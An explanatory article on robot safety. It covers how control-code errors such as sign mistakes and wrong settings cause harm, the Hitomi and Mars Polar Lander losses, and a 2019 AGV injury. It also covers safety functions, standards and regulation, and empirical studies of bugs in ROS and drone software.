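# Robot Safety: Errors in Control Code and Exploration of Unfamiliar Environments

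## How a robot's program produces motion, and how it can produce harm

Robot safety is the branch of engineering that tries to keep robots from injuring people, damaging their surroundings or destroying themselves. A robot here is any machine that takes measurements and moves under the control of a program, such as a welding arm, a driverless taxi or a satellite that turns to face a star. Much of the danger is mechanical, like the danger of working near a forklift, but some of it comes from the program. The program may contain a mistake that makes the robot do something its makers never wanted, or it may run exactly as written and take the robot somewhere nobody prepared it for, such as a patch of soft sand.

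### The control loop

A robot's controller is the program that reads its sensors and computes its motor commands, many times a second. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) describes this process for factory arms in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of its technical manual. Sensors detect the positions of the arm and nearby objects, and a computer processes the signals and sends commands to the arm and any tool it carries.

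A warehouse cart that has to park on a mark one metre short of a shelf is a simpler example than an arm. Its controller repeats four steps, perhaps fifty times a second. First, it senses, using a laser to measure the distance to the shelf and counters to record how far the wheels have turned. Second, it estimates the cart's position and speed by combining these readings, since wheels slip and lasers are noisy. Third, it uses that estimate to plan a path to the mark and a speed along it. Fourth, it commands the motors by converting the planned speed into a current for each one. The cart moves, the next readings reflect the move, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this feedback. Because the controller can act only on its estimate, a bad estimate can do as much damage as a bad command.

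The facts that matter for what happens next make up the state. For the cart, position and speed will nearly do. Speed has to be in there, since two carts at the same spot, one rolling and one at rest, will be in different places a second later. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that tries to give control engineers and machine-learning researchers a common vocabulary, use "policy" and "controller" for the same thing. They write the robot's motion as a function:

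next state = f(state, command, noise)

The function f is the robot's dynamics, and the noise stands for everything the model leaves out, such as a slipping wheel. Because of the noise, one command in one state can have several outcomes. For example, the cart, braking at full speed, might stop on the mark nine times in ten and slide ten centimetres past it the tenth time. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model that lists the states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the robot got there. An MDP usually also includes a reward, a number that scores how well each step serves the task.

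The robot often lacks those probabilities. If nobody has measured how slippery the warehouse floor is, the cart could find out by braking hard once in an empty aisle, where it has no other reason to brake. This is called exploration, which means acting partly to learn about the surroundings or the robot's own dynamics.

### Why a small mistake can grow

A mistake in the cart's controller becomes a force at the wheels within a fiftieth of a second, and if that force crushes someone's hand, correcting the program won't undo the injury. A mistake in a payroll program has no effect until somebody acts on the wrong number, and even then a clerk can usually reverse the payment. OSHA lists unexpected movements and unexpected program changes among the causes of contact and crushing injuries, and notes that robots can move fast and powerfully through a space much larger than their base. Their programs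 are often complex, and some movements happen so rarely that they surprise the people working nearby.

Feedback adds another problem because each output of the loop affects the next input. Let d be the cart's distance past its mark, and suppose the controller commands a speed proportional to d. If the sign is correct, the commanded speed is −k·d, so a cart that has gone too far backs up. The gain k sets how strongly the controller corrects. The distance then follows d(t) = d₀·e^(−kt), where d₀ is the starting distance. With k = 1 per second, an overshoot of 1 cm shrinks to less than a tenth of a millimetre in five seconds.

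If the minus sign is missing, a cart that is 1 cm too far forward drives forward, which increases both d and the commanded speed. The solution becomes d(t) = d₀·e^(kt). After two seconds the cart is 7 cm off, and an onlooker might not notice anything. After three seconds it is 20 cm off, and after 4.6 seconds it reaches the shelf, travelling at one metre per second.

Starting a hundred times closer to the mark, with an initial error of a tenth of a millimetre, delays the collision by only 4.6 seconds. A higher gain improves the correct controller but makes the flipped one crash sooner, after 2.3 seconds at k = 2. A speed limit outside the faulty code does help. If the motors cannot exceed 0.2 metres per second, the cart still hits the shelf, but slowly and after seven seconds.

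Many mistakes do not grow like this. If the programmer had got the sign right but k wrong by a fifth, the cart would still park, only a bit faster or slower than planned. Feedback compensates for that sort of error, which makes the bug hard to find by watching the cart.

An error much like the flipped sign destroyed the X-ray telescope Hitomi less than six weeks after its launch. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japanese space agency JAXA, reconstructs the loss. On 26 March 2016, after a routine turn, the onboard estimate of the satellite's rotation stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour, although the satellite was not rotating. The controller tried to cancel this rotation with its reaction wheels (flywheels that turn the craft by spinning the other way), which made the satellite rotate. Hitomi's star tracker had the correct orientation, but by then its readings differed from the running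 estimate by more than one degree, and the system was designed to discard such readings.

Over several hours, momentum built up in the wheels towards their limit. The satellite then switched to a protective mode that uses thrusters to stop any rotation and find the sun. Four weeks earlier, an operator had uploaded new thruster settings in which several values were negative but should have been positive. In JAXA's simplified example, the software should fire thrusters 2 and 4 for 100 units of time to produce a turning force in the negative direction. With the wrong signs, it computes firing times of 0, −100, 0 and −100 for the four thrusters. To save fuel, it then subtracts the smallest time from all four, which leaves 100, 0, 100 and 0. Thrusters 1 and 3 therefore fire instead, producing a force in the opposite direction. On the satellite, this error sped up the rotation that the thrusters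 were meant to stop, and JAXA estimates that the solar panels broke off at their bases about half an hour later. No telemetry survives from this last phase, so the account of it relies on simulation, though ground observations of the debris roughly agree with the spin rate at which the panels should have failed.

Some machines run away without any sign error, as soon as the controller stops or falls behind. Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, analyses a stick balanced on its end. Gravity makes it topple at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the stick's length. For a one-metre stick the rate is about 3 per second, three times that of the runaway cart, and shorter sticks fall faster. Rockets and some fighter aircraft behave the same way. The Saab Gripen, an unstable fighter, crashed on landing in 1989 during one of its first test flights, and Stein partly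 blames its control system. Switching such machines off does not make them safe. An emergency stop that freezes a factory arm would topple a two-legged robot, possibly onto the person who pressed the button.

### Four sources of danger

People tend to call any accident involving a computer a "malfunction", even though different kinds of accidents need different remedies. A coding error, or bug, is a place where the program does not do what its programmers intended, such as the missing minus sign in the cart's code. In principle, anyone can find a bug by comparing the code with what it was meant to do.

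When the specification is wrong, the code correctly carries out a faulty intention. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson uses the Mars Polar Lander as an example in *Engineering a Safer World*. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors gave off brief spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such a signal meant touchdown, so the software shut down the engines and the lander fell. The requirements didn't say that the software should ignore the leg sensors while the craft was more than forty metres up. The software met its requirements, so testing it against them would not have revealed the problem.

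A program has a missing capability when it runs as written but has no instructions for the situation the robot is in. Leveson mentions an F-18 fighter that was lost after it entered an attitude the engineers had assumed was impossible, so the software had no instructions for it. Missing capabilities mostly show up outside a robot's design conditions, which are the terrain, weather, objects and tasks for which its makers built and tested it. Leveson groups missing capabilities with wrong specifications as flaws in the requirements, but it is useful to separate them because they need different fixes. One added sentence in the requirements might have saved the Mars lander, whereas a robot that cannot handle soft sand needs a new ability or needs to stay off the sand.

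The remaining source of harm is a hardware fault, in which a part breaks, wears out or gives false readings. On a hydraulic machine, a burst line can drop the arm onto a worker. Engineers have long protected against such faults by duplicating parts, since two pumps seldom fail together. Duplicating a program gives much less protection, because two computers running the same code on the same inputs will make the same mistake at the same time.

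Leveson argues that nearly all serious accidents involving software over the preceding twenty years resulted from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The supporting data come from Lutz's study of 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors arose mostly from gaps between the written and the needed requirements, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft. This is good evidence about spacecraft but weaker evidence about robots in general, because errors found in system testing have passed earlier checks that catch simple coding mistakes, and few robot makers check as thoroughly as a planetary mission does. Records of bugs in ordinary robot software are better evidence of how often coding errors make robots dangerous.

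Real accidents also mix the sources. A second F-18 was lost when a mechanical failure made inputs arrive faster than the software could handle, which exposed a missing capability. The Hitomi accident is harder to classify. The rule that rejected the star tracker's correct readings was a design decision, and the software applied it as designed. JAXA found that the project's requirements covered good observing conditions in detail but included little about safety. The negative thruster values were a data-entry error, similar to a bug but outside the code, so a code review would not have found them. The operator was doing this work for the first time, with no manual and a tool made for experts, and nobody ran the simulation that would have tested the result.

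### The robot's safety and other people's

Hitomi hurt nobody. There are no people near a rover on Mars, so "safe" there means that the rover survives, while in a factory it means first of all that the workers do. Protecting the machine often protects people too, since a cart that avoids collisions spares both itself and the people in the aisle. But the two goals can conflict. Suppose a delivery drone loses a motor over a street market and can still steer a little. Landing on the nearest flat ground, which is full of shoppers, would probably save the drone, so a method designed only to keep the machine intact would land there. Ditching in the canal would destroy the drone but injure no one.

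Leveson separates a system's mission from the constraints on how it may pursue that mission. A delivery drone's mission is to deliver the parcel, and one constraint is that it must not land on people. Constraints can also conflict with each other. An automated train's doors must stay shut unless the train is at a platform, but in an evacuation they must open wherever the train is.

### Learning by trial and error

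A program can also improve its own policy by trying actions and keeping the ones that earn more reward. In a video game, a bad action means losing some points and restarting, but a bad action by a robot can destroy it or trap it somewhere it cannot leave. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) names safe exploration as one of five practical problems for AI safety for this reason. A common way to explore is to occasionally pick an action at random. If the cart did that for one command in a hundred, it would make a random move every two seconds, even if someone was standing in front of it.

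According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), a robot is allowed to do its task badly while it learns, but it has to be safe from the first attempt, when it knows least. Designers can write some protection by hand. Amodei and colleagues describe a learning helicopter with a fixed rule that overrides its policy and makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but nobody can list in advance everything that could go wrong for a robot on a search-and-rescue operation.

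## A factory injury after a software change, and the safety functions meant to prevent it

On 24 May 2019, a software change put a factory worker in hospital. She was labelling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle (AGV), a driverless truck that carries loads around a plant. The vehicle's software had excluded the area where she was working until someone changed it to count the area as "free". At 1:15 p.m. the vehicle set down a pallet of tile there and pinned her against another pallet. A coworker tried to press the emergency stop button at the back of the vehicle, but the button failed. The accident dislocated and fractured her hip.

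This account comes from The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. Its only source is OSHA accident record 116785.015. The entry gives the vehicle's make, Messersi, but not the employer or location. It also does not specify who changed the software, whether the change was intentional, or whether the vehicle had sensors that should have detected a person. The word "failed" is ambiguous too, because the button may not have worked or the coworker may not have managed to press it.

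The vehicle did what its settings allowed, so the change was probably not a bug in the strict sense. If a planner wanted more room for pallets and forgot that people worked there, the specification was wrong. If someone marked the wrong area by accident, it was a data-entry error like the one in Hitomi's thruster values. Either way, the vehicle's code could have passed every test.

### Protection outside the control program

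Engineers add safety functions so that people's safety does not depend on the control program alone. They build these functions to a stated reliability and keep them separate from the ordinary control program. Common examples are an emergency stop, a speed limit and a protective field, and the warehouse cart from the previous section could have all three.

The cart's emergency stop is a button in a circuit that has to stay closed for the motors to receive power. Pressing the button opens the circuit, as does a broken wire. A relay then cuts the power, and spring-loaded brakes clamp the wheels. The control program can keep sending commands, but they no longer reach the motors. A good design uses two contacts and two relays, with a monitor that checks whether they agree, so that one stuck contact cannot keep the stop from working.

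To enforce the speed limit, a small separate computer reads its own wheel sensors and cuts the power if the cart goes too fast. Factory arms have a similar limit while a programmer stands within reach to teach them their movements. OSHA gives a maximum of 250 millimetres per second for this work.

A protective field is an area around the robot that has to stay empty. A laser scanner sweeps the floor ahead of the cart many times a second and compares each distance with a stored outline, and if anything is inside the outline, the cart stops. The field has to be longer than the stopping distance, which is

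v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², the cart needs 0.7 metres to stop from 1 metre per second and 2.4 metres from twice that speed. Many vehicles therefore switch between several fields as their speed changes.

Engineers keep these functions separate mainly because a program is unreliable at detecting its own mistakes. If the cart's controller wrongly registers the aisle as empty, a speed check inside the same controller will probably use the same wrong information. Separate safety code is also easier to check. A plant may change its routes every week, and nobody could recheck the whole control program each time, but the code that compares a distance with an outline is short and seldom changes. OSHA notes that the safety-related parts of a robot's control system face stricter requirements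 for design, implementation and testing than the rest.

### What a performance level means

The international standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a (the weakest) to e (the strongest). Each level corresponds to a range for the average hourly probability of a dangerous failure, which is one that leaves the function unable to protect anybody, such as a relay losing its ability to cut the power. If the hourly rate λ is constant, the chance of at least one such failure in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), where t is 8,760 for a year of non-stop operation.

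| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of at least one in a year of non-stop operation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 8% to 58% |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 2.6% to 8% |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9% to 2.6% |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.09% to 0.9% |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.009% to 0.09% |

Level d is a common requirement for industrial robots. At the highest failure rate it allows, one vehicle in 114 would lose the function in a year, and a company with a hundred such vehicles would have a 58% chance of at least one failure in a year.

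A dangerous failure injures someone only if they need the safety function before anyone notices the fault, so regular testing greatly reduces the risk. If an emergency stop fails at the highest rate allowed by level d and staff test it once a day, a fault lasts twelve hours on average, and the chance of finding the stop broken at any given moment is about one in 80,000. With one test a year, the chance is about one in 230. A working stop at this level would have been very unlikely to fail when the coworker reached for it in 2019. Poor maintenance, a weaker design or a button that nobody managed to press seem likelier explanations, though the public account is not enough to confirm the cause.

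The hourly figure mostly covers parts that wear out or break at random. A faulty line of code fails whenever the conditions that trigger it occur, which may be regularly or never, so the standard instead prescribes how developers should write and test safety software. The figure also leaves out wrong settings, such as a level e scanner whose field is drawn in the wrong place, so that it misses a person in the same spot every time.

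### What could have prevented the injury

A steel rail between the worker and the vehicle's lane would have been the surest protection, because no software change could have removed it. The next best option would have been to enforce the excluded area as a safety function in a separate safety controller. The vehicle would then have stopped at the area's edge even if the route software had treated the area as free. OSHA lists such space-limiting functions among the ways to restrict a robot's movements.

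That arrangement fails if the same person can change both settings. OSHA therefore suggests that employers monitor the checksum of the safety settings, a short number computed from all of them that almost always changes when any setting does. Employers can tell from the checksum that a setting has changed, but not whether the change was sensible. The checksum would not have helped here if the excluded area was stored with the ordinary routes, because the safety settings would have stayed the same.

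A protective field might have stopped the vehicle before the pallet reached the worker. But to set down a pallet beside another one, a vehicle has to drive right up to an object, which it couldn't do if the field stopped it for every object. Designers therefore often shrink the field or switch off part of it at drop-off points, which the vehicle identifies from its position on a map. On a vehicle built this way, the ordinary setting that marks an area as free for pallets could also weaken the field there, even with no fault in the safety function. No public information shows whether this happened in 2019.

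A field can also miss a person outside its outline. In December 2015 a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling company. According to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*, its sensors were designed to stop it for an obstacle until a worker removed the obstacle. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* reports the investigators' view that the man probably bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull away a piece of plastic, without first putting the vehicle into emergency stop. He was outside the sensor's path, so once the plastic was gone, the vehicle resumed work and the forks came down on him. Newer safety filters, which use a model of the robot's motion to check each action, also depend on someone describing the forbidden states correctly.

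A lower speed limit would have given the labeller only limited protection. Slowing a one-tonne load from 1 metre per second to 0.25 cuts its kinetic energy from 500 joules to about 31 and gives people more time to step aside. But the vehicle's motors can push just as hard at low speed, and someone standing between two pallets may have nowhere to go.

The emergency stop was the last safeguard, because the coworker could use it only after noticing the danger. By then the pallet may already have been against her hip. A working stop could have limited how hard the vehicle pressed, but it would not have moved the pallet away. This is one reason machine-safety standards treat emergency stops as a backup to guards and sensors.

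### How often software causes robot injuries

Most recorded robot injuries differ from this one. On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker went into a robot cell, the enclosed area around one or more robots, to adjust a sensor, then had the operator restart the equipment and watched three robots complete two cycles. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, the worker entered one robot's area during the third cycle and was killed when the descending arm struck their head. The account mentions no software fault, and the arm may have moved exactly as programmed.

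The death was typical in this respect. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths by searching a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless". In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim. Maintenance was under way in at least 24. Where the reports described the maintenance, most of the victims had been clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The share of deaths during maintenance was higher in the later years (16 of 22 from 2005 to 2017). Layne warns that the reports had also become more detailed, so maintenance deaths may not have become more common.

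Studies of injuries point the same way. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, sorted 369 accidents in Korea by their direct cause:

- They attributed 237 to unsafe behaviour, including 148 in which someone had gained access to a dangerous place or part.
- They attributed the other 132 to unsafe conditions. The largest groups here were "maloperation" (35 cases), which mixes operators' mistakes with robot malfunctions, troubleshooting (29), and faulty repairs and breakdowns (26).

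Maintenance accounted for 43% of the accidents and operation for 46%. But many of the operation accidents also happened during an interruption, such as when a worker removed a foreign object without properly stopping the robot.

Lee and colleagues do not classify software errors separately. If these errors all fall under unsafe conditions, they caused at most 36% of the accidents, and probably far fewer, since that class also includes hardware faults and human mistakes. But this limit depends on how investigators classify each accident. Someone who found the labeller between two pallets in 2019 could easily have recorded the cause as "access to a dangerous place", although the place was safe until the software changed.

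The largest of these collections, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,076 claims and shows that many injuries have nothing to do with control code. In 202 claims the robot had no power, so no command could have moved it, and another 352 lacked enough detail to tell whether the robot had power. About a fifth of the claims involved overexertion, such as a back strained while lifting robot parts. The yearly number of claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed, but they could not calculate a rate because they had no count of robots or of hours worked near them.

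Software errors therefore do not seem to be the main cause of injuries from fixed industrial robots. More often, a robot carries out its normal program while a person is in a space that was supposed to be empty. Cutting and locking off the power before anyone enters would prevent many of these accidents, whether or not the code has bugs. This works only if people follow the procedure, and they have long skipped it. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker who died in 1981 after climbing over a robot's safety fence. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but his colleagues did not know this.

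There is much less evidence on mobile robots. They were involved in 7 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study and 64 of the Ohio claims. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) found a larger share, with mobile robots causing 23 of 77 accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022, mostly breaking people's legs and feet. A vehicle that shares the floor with workers has no cage, so its software and settings must provide some of the protection that a fence provides around a robot arm. Errors in them ought to matter more as a result, but none of these studies counts such errors. Defects in road vehicles are better documented, because a recall such as Waymo's has to describe the defect.

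### The rules in force and in preparation

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Posch explains that part 1 is for robot manufacturers and part 2 covers complete systems and their integration. The 2025 edition sets out the required reliability of safety functions in more detail, incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, and adds cybersecurity requirements. The standard would not have applied to the vehicle in the 2019 accident, because driverless trucks have their own standards. In the United States the relevant one is ANSI/ITSDF B56.5, which the trade publication MHL News mentioned after an automated guided vehicle (AGV) pinned and killed a worker who oversaw the AGVs at a Kraft warehouse in Illinois.

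Standards are further behind for humanoid and legged robots, which can fall over in an emergency stop. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, but it had no publication date as of September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a guide for European buyers. The guide reviewed five planned ISO texts, none of which had been published when it was written. A new edition of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, was in its final approval stage. The applicable standard depends on the job, so the same humanoid may need to meet different rules on a production line than as a service robot.

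The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, whether or not these texts are finished by then, and the delays to parts of the EU's AI Act do not change that date. Manufacturers normally show that they comply by following a recognised standard. Without one, the maker of a walking robot has to show in some other way that the robot meets the Regulation's general requirements.

Several of those requirements address the kind of change that preceded the 2019 accident. Under the Regulation as adopted in 2023, faults in a control system's hardware or software must not lead to hazardous situations. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine may alter settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its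 safety software for five years after each upload. This log could help investigators establish when a change was made, although a map of pallet positions might not count as safety software. Anyone who modifies a machine so heavily that it needs new protective measures can take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

The Regulation has further rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning their behaviour or logic can change after they leave the factory. Their control systems must not let them act outside their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Where software makes safety-related decisions, the machine must record data about those decisions and keep it for a year. If a safety function itself relies on self-evolving machine learning, the manufacturer cannot certify it alone and needs an independent assessment body. That last rule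 may well cover a vehicle that learns to recognise the people it should stop for, but it does not cover one that learns better routes and uses a fixed, separate laser scanner to stop for people.

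## What studies of recorded bugs in robot software found

Software faults seldom appear in injury records, but programmers keep their own records of bugs. Much robot software is open source and hosted on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a problem and see each past change to the code, with its date and a short explanation. Researchers search these records for words such as "bug" and "fix", then read each report and its repair to work out what went wrong.

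Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, collected 885 bugs from 80 projects for robots that an AI model helps to control, such as the humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree. They started with 6,813 problem reports and proposed changes, plus 17,127 changes to code. They kept a bug only if it had an undesirable effect and either they could reproduce it or the report showed how in pictures or video. Pairs of researchers labelled the bugs separately before comparing answers, and they agreed fairly well (a kappa score of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

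Liao and colleagues counted 42 symptoms of conflict or collision and 89 of abnormal motion, such as a jittering arm. Symptoms found in any software were more common, with 170 program crashes, 136 display errors and 88 programs that hung. The counts are approximate. They write that 316 of 840 symptoms are specific to AI-driven robots, but the rows of their table add up to 348, and they once give the number of abnormal motions as 83 instead of 89. The 42 conflicts and collisions were not all real accidents, since the category includes collisions in a simulated world, and half of them arose in the projects' simulation code.

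The AI models caused few of these problems. Ordinary programming mistakes account for 35 of the 42 collisions and 87 of the 89 abnormal motions. The most common mistake overall was to give a variable a wrong starting value or none at all, which led to 16 of the collisions and 27 of the abnormal motions. Liao and colleagues found only 118 AI-specific causes among the 885 bugs, though they emphasise that these causes tend to affect how a robot moves. The records may understate the AI's share, because when a trained model misjudges a scene, there is no faulty line of code to repair and perhaps nobody files a bug report.

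### How ROS components exchange messages

The other large study of 2025, *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues), looked at bugs at the boundaries between components. The bugs came from ten projects that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), the most widely used open-source framework for robots. Despite its name, ROS is a set of tools and libraries that usually runs on top of Linux.

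A ROS program consists of nodes, which are separate programs with one job each. The warehouse cart from the first section might have a node for the laser, one that estimates the cart's position, one that plans its path and one that drives the motors. They can exchange messages in three ways:

- A topic is a named channel. The laser node publishes every scan to a topic called "scan", and any node that subscribes to "scan" receives it. The laser node need not know who is listening, or whether anyone is.
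- A service is a question with an answer. The planning node might ask another node for the battery level and wait for the reply.
- An action is for jobs that take a while, such as driving to shelf 12. One node sends the goal, and another accepts or rejects it, reports progress and finally sends the result. The node that sent the goal can cancel it halfway.

When a message arrives, ROS runs a callback, a function the programmer wrote for that kind of message. A scheduler called the executor decides when each callback runs and whether two may run at once. In one bug that Chen and colleagues describe, a callback waited for another to finish, but the programmer had put both in a group whose members could not run at the same time. The second callback could not start until the first finished, so the node froze.

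This loose arrangement lets a team replace the cart's laser without changing the path planner, but it also makes nodes depend on names and conventions that ROS mostly does not check. If the new laser's node publishes to "laser_scan" while the position node still subscribes to "scan", both start normally but no data flows between them. Developers' mistakes in connecting and naming nodes and channels caused 23 of the 121 bugs that Chen and colleagues analysed.

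The researchers started with 1,402 bug reports that developers had marked as closed. Keyword searches and manual checks narrowed these to 364 interaction bugs, and the researchers picked a third of them at random to get the 121. Of these, 83 were in interactions between nodes, 18 in interactions between software and hardware, and 20 in how the robot dealt with its surroundings. The researchers could establish the effect on the robot for 86 bugs. The most common effect was a software crash (27 bugs). Another 11 bugs kept the robot from starting its task, 7 kept it from ending a movement properly, and 4 produced paths that ran through obstacles.

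### From a mistake in the code to a wrong movement

The worst case in Chen and colleagues' study began when a user cancelled a task while the robot was driving. The cancel request crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving even after it hit an obstacle.

A robot can keep moving after its controller crashes, because many motor drivers hold the last speed they received until a new one arrives. If the cart's controller crashes just after commanding 0.5 metres per second, the cart keeps driving at that speed. In another bug in the same navigation software, the code failed to handle an error and the robot got stuck on its last velocity command. The usual protection is a timeout in the motor driver, which stops the wheels if no command has arrived for, say, half a second. The cart would then roll 25 centimetres before it began to brake. A timeout won't help if the faulty node keeps sending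 the old speed.

Other bugs arise because a message contains a number without specifying its unit or what it measures. If one node sends a heading correction of 2, meaning degrees, and the next node reads it as radians, the cart turns by 115 degrees. Chen and colleagues describe a steering controller that treated a position command as a speed command. A vehicle told to turn its wheels to 0.2 radians (11 degrees) would keep turning them at 0.2 radians per second, and after three seconds they would be at 34 degrees. Sign errors like the one in the first section also occur. One controller computed the robot's rate of turn with the wrong sign, so a robot turning left at 10 degrees per second would be recorded as turning right, and after three seconds its estimated heading would be 60 degrees off.

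*ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 221 ROS bugs, packaged so that other researchers can rerun the faulty software. Twenty of the bugs gave the robot a wrong model of itself or of the world, through wrong units, missing conversions or mixed-up coordinates. In one, a wrong parameter name made the robot report its position (x, y, z) as (x, x, x).

Data can also be correct but too old. If the cart is driving towards a person at 2 metres per second, a laser scan that is half a second old shows the person one metre further away than they really are. ROS messages can therefore carry a timestamp, and a node can discard anything stale. The code that handles timestamps can also have bugs. One ROBUST entry concerns software that left the timestamp off its reports of joint positions, so the receiving nodes ignored fresh data as if it were stale. In another, the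 programmer used absolute time where the code needed relative time. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity had trouble in mid-flight because its camera images had wrong timestamps.

Timing errors can also occur within a single node. In a bug that Chen and colleagues trace, the node that estimates a robot's position receives a new map, and one callback deletes the old map from memory. If a laser scan arrives at the same moment, a second callback tries to use the deleted map, and the node crashes. The two messages have to arrive almost together, so the software could easily pass many tests before crashing.

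Some robots move wrongly even though the code in every node is correct, because the nodes are badly connected or configured. If a node looks for a setting under a misspelt name, ROS may use a default value without warning. Timperley and colleagues list 28 faults in such run-time settings. In two ROBUST entries, wrong joint limits made arms collide with themselves or reach for positions they could not physically get to. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (2024) attributes many misconfigurations to unstated and unchecked assumptions in components, and some of the resulting errors appear only once the robot is operating.

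### Mostly ordinary mistakes

The mistakes in ROBUST, like those in the sample of AI-driven robots, were mostly ones any programmer might make. Its 221 bugs come from seven ROS systems, including a small educational robot, a service robot, drivers for two makes of factory arm and a link to drone autopilots. (The counts for the seven systems add up to only 208, perhaps because some entries belong to other packages.) General programming mistakes, such as a wrong operator or a loop that never ends, contributed to 123 of the bugs. Problems with building and installing the software contributed to 77, and a bug could count under both. More than half of the repairs changed twelve lines or fewer.

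A small mistake can have a large effect on the robot, but often it has none. Timperley and colleagues judged that 106 of the bugs had no meaningful effect on the robot as a whole. In 63 of these cases the software would not even build, so there was nothing to run. Of the rest:

- 44 made the robot behave incorrectly, for instance by turning the wrong way.
- 42 disabled some function, such as the camera.
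- 26 made the robot stop responding to its operator. In one of these, the program ignored the signal that should have shut it down.
- 18 slowed the robot down or misreported its condition.

Some bugs belong to more than one of these groups. Many reports did not include what the robot had physically done, so the researchers made an educated guess.

*An exploratory study of autopilot software bugs in unmanned aerial vehicles* covers 569 bugs in two open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, and identifies eight types specific to drones, including mistakes in limits, mathematics, parameters and initialisation. Wrong limits and starting values can occur in any program, but in an autopilot they may determine how steeply an aircraft banks.

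### Whether simulation can catch them first

A simulator replaces the robot's body and surroundings with equations. It gives the control program artificial sensor readings, computes how the robot would respond to the program's motor commands, and uses the result to produce the next readings. The program runs the same loop as on a real robot, but collisions do no physical damage. Roboticists have often assumed that important bugs show up only on real machines, because a simulator simplifies so much.

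Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, shared that assumption until they checked it against ArduPilot, which runs on more than a million vehicles. They filtered about 29,000 code changes down to 333 candidates. Two researchers judged each candidate independently, and a third settled disagreements. This left a set of 228 bugs from the software for copters, planes and rovers.

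Only 10 of the 228 bugs needed physical hardware to appear. Another 13 needed several events at once, and 22 depended on surroundings, such as wind, hills or an unreliable sensor. At least 183 (80%) needed none of these conditions. Configuration mattered more, since 81 bugs appeared only with particular settings. A team that tests its drone in a single configuration would miss many of those, however good the simulator.

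One of the bugs came from a missing "break" in ArduPilot's code for handling commands. The code has a separate case for each command, and in C++ the program runs on from one case into the next unless a "break" stops it. The case for releasing the parachute had none, so the program carried on into a motor test. A copter that was supposed to be disarmed would arm itself and spin a motor, possibly while someone was holding it. The bug appears in simulation after two commands, "disarm" and "parachute", if the parachute feature is switched on, and it doesn't require wind, an obstacle or a broken sensor.

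A drone study from three years later seems to contradict this. In *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Taylor, Boubin and colleagues (2021) examined reported bugs in ArduPilot and PX4 and stressed that some have symptoms detectable only in flight. Mishandled sensor readings were the leading cause of bug-related crashes.

"In flight" can include simulated flight, which runs the same control program, and Taylor, Boubin and colleagues themselves used simulation to study the sensor bugs. Both groups therefore treat simulation as a way to expose bugs that someone reading the code might miss. But the simulated flights of 2021 showed that the public records understate how often sensor bugs occur and how much harm they do. The 2018 count of 22 bugs that depend on surroundings, including those triggered by unreliable sensors, comes from such records, so it is probably too low.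 If so, simulation is still useful, but the simple tests that suffice for most recorded bugs would miss more of the unrecorded ones.

Finding sensor bugs takes a much larger search. In *Avis*, Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a tool that makes a drone's sensors fail systematically during simulated flights. They point out that the result depends on which sensor fails and when. Suppose a drone has five sensors, and each could fail in any second of a ten-minute flight. Testing every single failure takes 3,000 flights, or 50 hours on one computer at ten times normal speed, which ArduPilot's own tests use. Testing every pair of failures takes 3.6 million flights, or nearly seven years, so a tool has to select carefully which failures to test.

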